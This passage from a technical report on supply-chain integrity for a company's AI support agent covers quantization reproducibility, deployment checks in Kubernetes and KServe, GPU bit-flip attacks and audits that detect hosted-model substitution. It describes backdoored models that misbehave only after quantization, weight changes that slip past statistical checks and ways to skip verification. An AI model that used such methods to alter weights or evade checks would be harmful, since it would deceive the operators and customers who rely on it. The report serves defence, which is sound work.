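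Real computers keep many more digits, so the difference is far smaller. It matters in quantization because the program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales have nearly the same error, rounding can lead the program to store a different scale, and often different codes, for the whole block.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and on an x86 machine running Linux. Each machine always reproduced its own result exactly, but the two machines' results differed for three of the four formats tested. After the researchers turned off floating-point contraction with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, the results matched for all four formats.

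The setting has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested only one small model on one collection of text, so results for larger models could differ. The developer of a packaging tool called ggufpacker had already identified the cause and proposed turning contraction off for everyone, but llama.cpp had not adopted the proposal by September 2026.

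### Tampering within honest variation

If legitimate builds differ, a verifier has to allow some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai tested statistical checks meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate differences. The checks detected random changes to more than a small fraction of one percent of the weights. A few carefully chosen changes passed every check and still altered the model's answer to a test question.

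The allowance also grows with the number of build environments the verifier has to consider. The researchers therefore recommend exact comparison, which requires the converter to fix or record the settings.

A rebuild can't reveal a problem in the original weights. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until it is quantized. Nobody has tampered with the conversion in that case, so every rebuild matches. Tillbrook should therefore test the quantized file, even if it has already tested the original.

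### Converting in-house

The simplest remedy is to do the conversion inside the company and treat it like any other release. For Tillbrook, that means:

1. Download the publisher's weights and verify the signature, if there is one.
2. Merge the adapter and quantize the result in a container with a fixed digest, with contraction off.
3. Repeat step 2 on a second machine and compare the digests.
4. Test the converted model.
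5. Put its digest in the manifest and sign the manifest.

The release system should also save and sign a record of the conversion (the digests are invented):

```
input      30 weight files           as the publisher signed them
input      adapter                   5d18f7c2
input      calibration data          c90e17ab
program    conversion container      7be2f406
settings   contraction off; recipe   3d5a88e1
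machine    x86-64
output     support-model.gguf        ae41d793
```

The record lets a colleague repeat the conversion a year later. By itself, it is weak evidence that the conversion was faithful, since somebody who altered the output could sign a record containing the altered file's digest. Repeating the conversion on a second machine can reveal the alteration, provided different people administer the two machines. The repeat doesn't need a GPU, because llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary processor. Both machines should keep the calibration data at the same path, because llama.cpp writes that path into the file and a different path would change the digest.

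Rebuilding only a random sample of the blocks takes less computation but can miss small alterations. If m of a file's N blocks are altered and the verifier rebuilds a small sample of k, the chance of catching at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the verifier needs to rebuild about 810,000 for a 95% chance. If only one is altered, the same chance requires rebuilding 95% of the file, which is nearly as much work as rebuilding all of it.

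IBM runs the conversion of its Granite models as a release process, using a public repository called *gguf* that accepts only models from the company's official account. The system can publish to a private test area first, and it checks that each converted model starts and answers. IBM also lists the llama.cpp release that worked for each model, such as b9850 for the Granite 4.2 language models, but not the compiler settings.

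The repository also shows why conversions need testing. An update to a software library caused some of IBM's vision models to have the wrong model type in a settings file. IBM's process now corrects that entry before conversion.

### When nobody can rebuild the file

Rebuilding suits quantization and merging, which are fixed calculations. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because GPUs often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and the order affects the rounding. Some quantization methods run on GPUs and may have the same problem, though Liu and Tsai didn't test them. When the result can't be reproduced exactly, a verifier has to rely on a record of how the weights were changed and on whoever vouches for that record.

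*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes running each conversion step in an isolated area of the processor that can sign a statement about the software running there. A helper program computes the digest of every input and output, notes the settings and operations, and signs the record with a key created inside that area. Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a merged and quantized model back through every step. The records go into a public log based on Sigstore's.

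The researchers tested a prototype on the fine-tuning of two small language models. In these tests, which they call preliminary, it added less than 8% to the training time. They didn't test quantization, and they write that hardware support for GPUs was still a difficulty. The GPU problem limits the prototype's use for Tillbrook, which trains its adapter on GPUs.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to the model's answers, including one that covers quantization. The table compares what the two proposals would record about a conversion.

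| | *Atlas* | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Original and converted weights | Digests of both | Digests of both, and of each layer |
| Conversion program | Hardware measurement of the running software | Name, release and digest |
| Recipe | Among the recorded settings | Name of the method only |
| Calibration data | Digest, as one of the inputs | No field |
| Size of the changes | Not recorded | Largest and average error in each layer |
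| Who vouches | A key held by the hardware | A key held by the converter |

The draft's format is more convenient because anyone can read and fill in the fields without special hardware. But the draft leaves out the calibration data and most of the recipe, both of which are needed for a rebuild. Its digest of the program identifies one build, but someone with another type of machine can't use it to work out how to make an equivalent one.

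The error figures in the draft's record would reveal crude tampering, but probably not the careful changes that Liu and Tsai's statistics didn't detect. The draft leaves each user to decide how much error is acceptable. It also lists models that misbehave only after quantization as a threat, but the record wouldn't expose them because their digests would be correct and their errors normal.

*Atlas* handles a dishonest converter better, as long as the hardware is secure and the verifier knows which conversion program to expect. Neither proposal is ready for a company to adopt as a standard. The first version of Sharif's draft expired on October 2, 2026, and the second, released in August, is still one person's submission.

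Researchers have also developed fingerprints, which compare two models' computations or outputs to judge whether one descends from the other. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one such method gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested. The method in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) worked well on quantized models but less well after fine-tuning or merging. Fingerprints can help a publisher prove that somebody copied its model, but they can't show that a conversion was faithful, because a copy with a hidden backdoor also descends from the original.

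### What a mid-sized company can use now

Tillbrook can already convert its weights in-house and compare two builds, using free software and a second ordinary server. It can't expect retraining to reproduce the adapter bit for bit, but it can sign a record of the base model, the training data, the code and the resulting adapter. It would then have to trust its training system, much as it trusts its build system for code.

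A company that has no staff for this should look for a converted copy from the model's own publisher, such as IBM's, so that it depends only on a party it already trusts. If it approves a stranger's copy, it should record that nobody has confirmed where the weights came from.

Some serving programs can also quantize weights while loading them. The signed files on disk then still match the manifest, but the GPU uses different values. A company that uses this option should list it in the manifest with the other settings and run its tests with it turned on.

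## Checking artifacts at deployment and while the agent runs

Tillbrook runs its agent on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops containers across a group of servers called a cluster. When customers send more messages, Kubernetes starts another copy of the agent. The new server then copies the weights from Tillbrook's storage to its disk, into its main memory and on to the GPU. Tillbrook can compare the weights with the signed manifest at four points.

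| Where the check sits | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Release pipeline | The files before upload | Changes in storage |
| Admission, when the cluster accepts a request to start the agent | The request, including the digests of container images | Files that the server fetches afterwards |
| Download | Every byte as it arrives | Later changes on the server's disk |
| Load | Every byte on its way into memory | Later changes in memory |

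A later check catches more, but it takes time while customers are waiting for the new server. The check in the release pipeline is still useful because it lets developers find a broken release before any server tries to run it.

### Why admission can't vouch for a later download

To start the agent, the release system sends Kubernetes a description of a pod, which is one or more containers that run together on one server. Programs called admission controllers can inspect, change or reject the description before Kubernetes accepts it. Red Hat's *The Sigstore Admission Controller* calls them the "last line of defense" against somebody who skips the release pipeline and deploys directly to the cluster. The controller typically acts only on the parts of a cluster labeled for it, so a pod in an unlabeled part starts unchecked.

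Admission control works well for container images. The description identifies the image by its digest, such as d94c3b16, and the admission controller confirms that Tillbrook signed that digest. The container runtime, the program that runs containers, downloads the image after this check and rejects it if its digest is different, so the image that runs is the one Tillbrook signed.

Often, though, the description contains only an address for the weights, such as `s3://tillbrook-models/support-agent/`, and a helper program downloads whatever it finds there. Suppose an admission controller looks up the address at 9:00, finds the approved files and accepts the pod. At 9:01 somebody replaces the adapter in storage, and at 9:02 the helper downloads the replacement. The agent then runs with the wrong adapter, even though the decision at 9:00 was correct. Even if the admission controller downloaded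 and hashed all 140 GB itself, it would not prevent this, because the helper downloads the files again.

### Four delivery paths in KServe

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Georgii Kliukovkin, July 2026) studies this problem in KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. According to KServe's documentation, its helper, the storage initializer, downloads the model to a local folder where the model server can read it.

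KServe has four delivery paths, and admission tools can verify two of them. The last two columns show the median time until a 140 GB model returned its first answer.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Can admission tools verify it? | First start on a server | Repeat start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image, run beside the model server ("modelcar") | Container runtime | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
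| Container image, mounted as a read-only volume | Kubernetes | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Container image, unpacked by the storage initializer | Storage initializer | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Loose files in object storage | Storage initializer | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

In the third path, packaging the model as a container image doesn't ensure that admission tools check it. The image has a digest, but the pod description passes the image's address to the storage initializer as an ordinary argument. Admission tools don't check those arguments for images, and the initializer downloads the model after they have finished.

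The two "yes" entries apply only if the description identifies the image by digest rather than by tag. For the mounted volume, existing admission tools also need custom configuration to find the image's address. Kubernetes made mounting images this way a stable feature only in version 1.36.

Repeat starts are fast with the first two paths because the server keeps a copy of the image. The first start takes about twice as long as a plain download, since the container runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it. A company that often adds copies of the agent on the same servers would therefore gain both speed and an easier check from packaging its model as an image. Most haven't done so. Kliukovkin describes loose files in object storage as the prevailing pattern, and Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* similarly finds that companies manage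 container images more carefully than model files. (Harbor makes software for storing both.)

### What it costs to hash 140 GB

For loose files, the check has to happen during or after the download. Kliukovkin compared the two using SHA-256 on a 140 GB download that took 37 minutes without hashing. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, too little to distinguish from chance. Hashing the files after the download added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes. For a 14 GB model, hashing afterwards added only 7.0%, because the server could still read much of the file from memory.

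The tests ran on one rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The storage service ran on the same machine to keep network delays out of the results. The files held random bytes and a tiny conventional model, so the start times don't include the minutes a language model may need to load onto a GPU.

The slow disk explains most of the 53.4%. At 125 MiB per second, one pass over 140 GB takes about 18 minutes. The download probably made two passes, since it read the files from the storage service and wrote them back to the same disk, and the separate hash added a third. The percentage would differ on other hardware, and with a very fast network, hashing could become the slow step unless Tillbrook hashes several weight files at once. Hashing during the download still makes sense because it avoids reading the files again.

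Kliukovkin has a stake in the results, having written both the code for the second and third delivery paths and the proposal that the hashing figures support. But Kliukovkin discloses this in the paper, includes the unflattering first-start times, and provides the test program and raw data so others can repeat the measurements.

The proposal, RFC #5789, would add the check to KServe's storage initializer. A company could specify an expected digest, a required signature in the OMS format, or both. The study measured only the time the digest takes. Verifying a signature adds time that doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) doesn't list a check of model signatures among the main features of the April 2026 release, and the proposal was still under review in July. KServe doesn't appear to have adopted it by late 2026, so a company that keeps loose files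 in object storage has to add its own check.

### The deployment check as an algorithm

Tillbrook's check for its weights and other model files could work like this:

```
policy:  signer    releases@tillbrook.example
         name      support-agent
         release   2026-11-18
         manifest  7d20...

1  fetch the manifest and its signature
2  if the signature is missing or invalid          -> refuse
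3  if the signer, name, release or manifest digest
   differs from the policy                         -> refuse
4  for each file in the manifest:
       download it, hashing each piece on arrival
       if the digest differs from the manifest     -> refuse
5  if the folder contains any other file           -> refuse
6  make the folder read-only and start the agent

   on any error or timeout                         -> refuse
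```

The first three steps need only the manifest, so a server can reject a release before the half-hour download.

Step 3 compares the name as well as the signer because one account may sign several products. Suppose Tillbrook also has an internal agent that lets its own staff refund up to 2,000 dollars, and the same release account signs both agents. An attacker who can write to storage could put the internal agent's files where the customer-support agent's files belong, and the signature would be valid. Checking the release number similarly rules out an older version. If the policy includes the manifest's digest, the name and release are redundant, but they make the error message much easier to understand. They are essential for servers that look up the latest release themselves.

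The policy has to come from somewhere an attacker can't write to. Kliukovkin's design assumes that the cluster's settings are trustworthy, since anyone who can rewrite them can remove the check. CoSAI argues that the company using a model should set this policy, not the publisher, partly because the company can then react faster. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account, Tillbrook can delete that signer from its list within the hour.

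A company can also add rules unrelated to tampering. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that rejected a correctly signed model because of the license listed in its bill of materials.

The check also depends on the program that performs it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that gave anyone who stole a single login token permanent signing access, although Sigstore's certificates are meant to expire within minutes. Tillbrook should update its verification program promptly and pin the program's digest like that of any other container. It should also periodically try to start a release with one altered byte, to confirm that the check blocks it.

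### Refusing to start, warnings and overrides

A check fails closed if the agent doesn't start when the check finds a mismatch or hits an error. Errors have to count because, if a server started the agent whenever it couldn't find a signature, an attacker who had altered the weights could get past the check by deleting the signature file.

Many companies can't block every model that fails the check on the first day, because some of their models aren't signed yet. KServe's proposal therefore includes a warn-only mode, which starts the agent anyway and records the problem. A month of warnings would show Tillbrook which releases would have failed. But the mode gives no protection by itself, and Kliukovkin recommends a time limit on it. In the proposal, each team's part of the cluster can have its own setting, but only an administrator of the whole cluster can change it, which prevents a team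 in a hurry from turning off its own check.

CC6.8 accepts detection as well as prevention, so warnings could satisfy it, but only if somebody acts on them. A warning that goes unread all weekend is a weak control for an agent that pays refunds.

An emergency override should name the digest of one manifest, need a second person's approval, alert the security team and expire after a few hours. If the signing service is down when Tillbrook urgently has to fix a bug that shows customers each other's addresses, this override would let the fix start without a signature. The server can still compare every file with the manifest, so only the signature check is skipped. Switching the whole cluster to warn-only mode would also let the fix start, but it would let anything else start too.

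Strict blocking also gives an attacker a new way to cause an outage. Someone who can change one byte of the stored weights can stop every new copy of the agent from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off as correct, which seems right for an agent that handles money, since the same attacker could otherwise choose which weights the agent runs. Copies already running continue to work, so the outage grows only as servers restart or traffic rises.

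Ordinary faults will probably block more starts than attacks do. In the 140 GB tests, Kubernetes repeatedly shut down the storage initializer for using too much memory, until Kliukovkin raised its limit fourfold. An expired certificate or a full disk would have the same effect on customers. Tillbrook can limit the damage by leaving old servers running until their replacements pass the check. It can also keep a second copy of the current release in storage under a different account. The server applies the same check to that copy, so using it doesn't weaken verification.

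### Sigstore's model validation operator

Sigstore's model validation operator checks models before they start. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, a company first records where the model and its signature are and who should have signed it, then labels each pod that uses the model. When somebody creates a labeled pod, the operator adds an init container, which has to finish before the main container starts. The init container verifies the signature and the files. If it fails, the agent doesn't start.

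An admission webhook adds the init container, but the check happens later, on the server. In *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models*, a developer with the username font calls this approach "more asynchronous" because the cluster accepts the pod first, and the pod then fails to start if the check fails. A true admission check would need access to the storage that holds the model. Sigstore hopes to add one for models packaged as container images, where it could verify a signed manifest without downloading the whole model.

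For now, checking on the server is the better design for loose files, since the check reads the files the agent will use. But it reads them after they arrive, in the separate pass that was slow in Kliukovkin's tests. The operator also can't pin a digest, so it accepts anything the expected account signed, which may include older releases. A company that signs every release under a new version tag could exclude old ones by ending the expected identity with that tag, as the project's example does.

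People can bypass the check without attacking it. A pod without the label gets no init container, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller*, the project's main page, also explains that notes on an individual pod can override the company's general settings and make the check skip certain files or allow unsigned ones. Anyone who can deploy a pod can therefore weaken its check. Tillbrook could use an ordinary admission rule to reject pods that lack the label or carry such notes, since both the label and the notes are in the pod's description.

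Sigstore still describes the operator as a proof of concept, but Red Hat includes it in its commercial signing product, Trusted Artifact Signer. *Chapter 1. Introduction* in Red Hat's notes for version 1.4 lists the admission controller for container images as generally available, and model signing and verification as a Technology Preview. Red Hat does not recommend these previews for production, according to its *Chapter 2. Technology previews*. A company can therefore buy a supported check for its images, but for its weights it has to run an experimental check or write its own.

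### Changes between the check and the use

Suppose the init container finishes checking the weights at 10:00 and the model server starts reading them at 10:01. Anyone who can write to the folder during that minute can replace a file that passed the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Another container in the same pod might have write access, and so might an engineer who opens a command line inside the pod.

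The gap may last much longer than a minute. If the model server crashes, Kubernetes often restarts only that container. The init container doesn't run again, so the server reloads whatever is in the folder by then. Saved results cause a similar problem. Spoczynski and Melara point out that slow checks lead operators to save and reuse the results, which become wrong if somebody later modifies the weights. An operator who does this should file each result under the files' digest, so that it applies only to the exact bytes that were checked and not to whatever the folder holds later.

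Making the folder read-only for the model server prevents accidental changes but doesn't stop another container that can write to it. Tillbrook should give each pod its own copy and let only the download step write to it. On Linux, fs-verity can also make a file read-only, store a Merkle tree for it and check each block against the tree when a program reads that block from disk. An administrator can still replace the entire file, so the server also has to check the file's overall digest when opening it.

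The gap disappears if the server hashes the same bytes it loads. Spoczynski and Melara want to close the gap, but they include an example program that reads the weight file to hash it and then opens the file again to load it, so somebody could replace the file in between. A safer program reads each piece of the file once, hashes it and puts that same piece into memory.

Some model servers, such as vLLM, can load a new adapter without restarting if the operator enables this, which helps companies that serve many customers with one base model. A check at startup misses any adapter loaded later. Tillbrook has only one adapter, so it can turn the feature off and treat each new adapter as a new release. A company that needs the feature should run the full check on every adapter before loading it. Hashing a 160 MB file takes about a tenth of a second. The company should also check that somebody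 approved the adapter for use with the base model and prompt already running, though Spoczynski and Melara note that current systems can't attest to such combinations.

### Weights altered in memory

Once the weights are loaded onto the GPU, changes to that copy don't show up in the files on disk. A bug in the serving program could overwrite part of the weights, and so could an attacker with enough access. Researchers have shown that one user of a GPU can corrupt another user's data without permission to write to it.

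Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto flipped single bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, while sharing it with another user. In one demonstration, a single flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the thousand categories it sorted pictures into. SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA confirmed the finding and pointed customers to error correction, a memory feature that repairs isolated flipped bits. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 10% with the feature turned on.

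According to *GPUThor* (2026), error correction was enough to stop that attack and three later ones. But in September 2026, *GPUThor* itself produced bit flips on GPUs with error correction turned on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* lists the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards as affected.

Tillbrook doesn't share its GPUs with strangers, so its risk is small. It should still leave error correction on, because memory sometimes fails without an attacker. A company that rents part of a shared workstation GPU has more reason to worry, and comparing files at startup would not help. The damage in the 2025 result is at least easy to notice, because a model reduced to guessing fails even the simplest test question, whereas a model with a hidden backdoor would pass.

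### Checking again while the agent runs

Sigstore's operator can repeat its check at a fixed interval, such as every ten minutes. That would be too often for Tillbrook's weights on the disk in Kliukovkin's tests, where one pass takes 18 minutes. With a fast disk, one processor core would need 50 to 100 seconds to check the weights, which is 8% to 17% of the core's time if the check runs every ten minutes and less than 3% if it runs hourly.

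Such a check finds files that somebody altered on disk. The changes usually don't affect the running agent, which loaded its weights at startup, but they would take effect at the next restart. An hourly check gives Tillbrook a chance to repair the folder before then. It does not detect changes in GPU memory.

After a failed re-check, the operator logs an error, leaves the container running and marks it as not ready. Kubernetes then normally stops sending it new requests. This is reasonable for one server with a damaged disk, but if all of Tillbrook's servers read from one shared volume, a single altered byte would take them all out of service at about the same time, even though each still had the correct weights in memory. Separate copies also avoid this problem.

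A program has to hash the weights in GPU memory to detect changes there. Spoczynski and Melara propose this, and one of their example commands repeats the check every 30 seconds, but they don't measure how much it would slow down the model. They give GPU memory speed as 1 TB per second or more, so reading 140 GB would take up to 0.14 seconds. Hashing takes longer than reading, and it would share the GPU with the agent. Checking every 30 seconds seems excessive for a company with its own GPUs, but a daily check at a quiet hour might be worthwhile.

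Tillbrook can get much of the benefit with less computation by using test questions. Every few minutes, a program sends the agent twenty questions with known answers, such as whether it may refund 80 dollars without approval, which takes a few seconds of GPU time. This test would catch badly corrupted weights, and often a wrong prompt or adapter, but not a change that affects only rare inputs.

A nightly restart replaces whatever is in memory with a newly checked copy, so an altered weight can't last longer than a day. The restart doesn't detect the alteration. Tillbrook has to delete and recreate the whole pod for the weights to be checked again. If it restarts only the model server, the init container doesn't run, and the agent loads its weights without a check.

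## Verifying a model that runs on someone else's machines

Suppose Tillbrook gives up its GPUs and uses a hosted model instead. The model runs on a provider's servers, and the agent calls it through the provider's programming interface (API). Of the 43 items in Tillbrook's manifest, 38 disappear, including all the weight files, the adapter, the tokenizer and the chat template. Tillbrook can still hash its agent code, prompt, tool descriptions, refund policy and memory rules. For the model, it has only the name it sends with every request.

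### Fixed versions and moving aliases

Some model names always refer to the same version, while others are aliases that the provider moves to newer versions. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias `chat-latest` moved on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. An agent that used this alias got a different model after each date, even if its own code hadn't changed.

A date in a model's name used to be a good sign of a fixed version, but newer names often have no date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated release of that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single fixed version, also without a date. Tillbrook therefore has to look up each name in the provider's documentation.

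The table compares the promises in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecation policy and Google's model list for its Gemini API.

| Provider | Promise about a fixed version | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration don't change | At least 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | Performance and behavior "remain consistent" | 6 months, or 3 for specialized variants; previews may get 2 weeks | Fail |
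| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | At least 2 weeks for previews | May go to a newer model |

Google made `gemini-3.7-flash` generally available on August 13, 2026, then deprecated it on October 8 and began routing requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Agents that named the older model kept working, but on a model their owners may never have tested. On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, requests produce errors when a model reaches its retirement date, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. For an agent that pays refunds, an error is safer than an automatic switch, but Tillbrook then needs an approved replacement ready.

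The notice periods are also not guaranteed. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Companies that resell a model may also set their own schedules. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure from March 9, 2026.

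The software around a model can change even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic says this can happen with its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities). On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If Tillbrook's agent used one of these models to judge photos of damaged parcels, its refund decisions could have changed that day.

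### What the customer can control

Tillbrook should put the model's name and the request settings in a file and list that file in its manifest. Changing the model then requires the same approval as changing the prompt. Companies that stored their prompts on OpenAI's platform have to move them into their own code by November 30, 2026, when OpenAI plans to shut down its prompt storage feature.

For every conversation, Tillbrook can log something like this:

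```
manifest           7d20...
model requested    claude-opus-5-5
model returned     claude-opus-5-5
fingerprint        none
```

If the model name in the provider's response differs from the one requested, the agent should stop or alert somebody. The provider supplies this name, so the check catches only changes the provider reports honestly.

Some APIs also return a fingerprint, a short code for the provider's current setup. In its API reference, Microsoft tells customers to use it to monitor changes. Schmalbach, a software developer, notes that the field is optional and that a new value doesn't reveal what changed. In an older forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer got two different fingerprints from the same model in four requests. When the fingerprint changes, Tillbrook should run its tests rather than assume the model is new.

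Regression tests, which repeat the same questions and compare the results with earlier ones, are more useful. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a customer asked Google whether it had swapped the model, because the scores for similar audio clips had become less consistent even though the customer's settings had not changed since April. If the customer had stored a set of clips and scores from April, they could at least have measured the change.

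A small test set can easily miss an infrequent failure. Suppose a change makes the agent wrongly approve an 80-dollar refund in 2% of conversations. Twenty test conversations would have a 33% chance of showing at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰), and Tillbrook would need about 150 for a 95% chance. It should run the larger set before adopting a new version, and perhaps every night as well. The refund tool's limit still applies in the meantime.

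Someone also has to act on the provider's notices. Anthropic emailed developers 60 days before Claude Opus 4.5's retirement date of November 23, 2026. OpenAI includes shutdown dates in a model list that programs can read, so Tillbrook can automatically create a task when a date appears.

### The provider as a subservice organization

In SOC 2, a subservice organization is an outside company whose controls a supplier needs to meet its own commitments. When the supplier sells an agent that uses a hosted model, the model's provider is usually a subservice organization. According to the US Department of Labor appendix, the supplier's management chooses between two ways of treating a subservice organization in the report.

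With the inclusive method, the system description covers both companies. The accountant also tests controls at both and gives an opinion that covers both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. Lorraine, in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, calls this method uncommon. A large model provider probably wouldn't admit a separate accountant for each of its thousands of customers.

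The carve-out method leaves the provider's controls out of the examination. According to Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*, the description must still state what the provider does and which types of controls the supplier expects it to have. Tillbrook might write that it expects the provider to "serve the model version named in each request", but Tillbrook's accountant doesn't test whether the provider does so.

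Tillbrook then has to look for evidence in the provider's SOC 2 report. The audit firm Schellman suggests checking whether the accountant gave an unqualified opinion (one without reservations), whether the tests found failures that matter to the service, and which controls the provider expects from its customers. Tillbrook should also look for a control that matches its assumption. If the report covers staff logins and data centers but not which weights the provider uses to answer a request, Tillbrook is relying on the provider's documentation and contract for that.

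An online shop that buys Tillbrook's agent can rely on Tillbrook's report for the controls it lists, such as approving the model name, logging the returned version and running regression tests. The shop can't treat a clean opinion on Tillbrook as an opinion on the model's provider.

### Comparing an API's answers with a reference

A customer can also test the model from outside. A model picks its words partly at random, so two honest answers to the same question usually differ, and a test has to compare many of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from an API with answers from the published weights of the same model. In their main experiments, they:

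1. took 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked for a continuation of each
2. collected an average of ten continuations per passage from each side, up to 50 tokens long
3. counted, for each pair of continuations of a passage, the positions where both had the same token
4. combined the average counts into a distance, D = (within the API) + (within the reference) − 2 × (between the two)
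5. calculated D repeatedly for pairs of samples from the reference alone, to learn how large it gets by chance.

If two answers from the same side agree in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sides agree in only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models, D should be close to zero.

The test had a median power (the chance of flagging a model that really is different) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between model families, but only about three in four swaps between some closely related models, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

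Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a company's hosted copy of one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test can't identify why an endpoint was flagged. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but their answers were also less varied than the reference's, possibly because of different sampling settings rather than different weights.

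Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, but all its endpoints passed. Either the quantization didn't affect the tested endpoints or the test missed it. The paper discloses that Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that the company didn't see the results before publication.

Customers of a closed model have no published weights to compare with, but they can compare the API's answers with its earlier ones, or a reseller's answers with those from the official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers. At one, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is faithful.

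### Quantized and partly substituted models

Repeating the same prompt ten times also makes an audit easy to recognize, and a dishonest provider could send just those requests to the model it claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor scores that answer and many answers from a local copy of the model, then ranks the scores. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank.

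The new test was the best of three methods at detecting hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, in all six settings. Quantization was harder to detect, and none of the three methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, two small open models. The new test did best in three of the four remaining cases, which included all the 4-bit versions.

A provider can also answer only some requests with a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. It measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

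z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Hₜ is the expected surprise at that token, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. An answer with a z above 3 is very unusual for the claimed model.

Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold derived from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

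Across 26 ordinary endpoints serving two open models, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit used 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in API charges, and needed two to eight minutes of GPU time. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute model answering 10% of the requests meant for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
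|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Related mixture-of-experts model | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

About 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. With short replies, the test flags the endpoint only if at least eight answers are unusual, so a substitute whose answers closely resemble the original model's can go undetected. For the previous release on its developer's own platform, the test had at most a 7% chance of detection with long replies, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

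The test also often misses heavy quantization. With short replies, it flagged endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. With long replies, the rate ranged from zero to 53%, and the endpoint with the highest rate also added its own system prompt.

Mei and colleagues report that, in their main comparison, Gao's and Zhu's tests never detected a substitution affecting 10% of requests. The comparison favors the newer method because Mei's team adapted both earlier tests themselves, and neither was designed mainly to detect substitution in a small share of requests. The team also simulated the substitution and generated the honest answers on their own machine. However, the main practical obstacle to such tests is false alarms on real endpoints, which the study measured directly.

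These results are of limited use to most companies that call closed models. The newest test requires the claimed model's weights. Gao's test requires matching sampling settings, but OpenAI doesn't let customers choose a temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Google deprecated its sampling settings in July 2026. Tillbrook can still compare the model's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change but can't show whether the first version was the right one.

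### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation would give Tillbrook evidence about the provider's machine itself. It requires a processor, and usually a GPU, that can protect a program's memory from the machine's operator and sign a report about the software. In outline:

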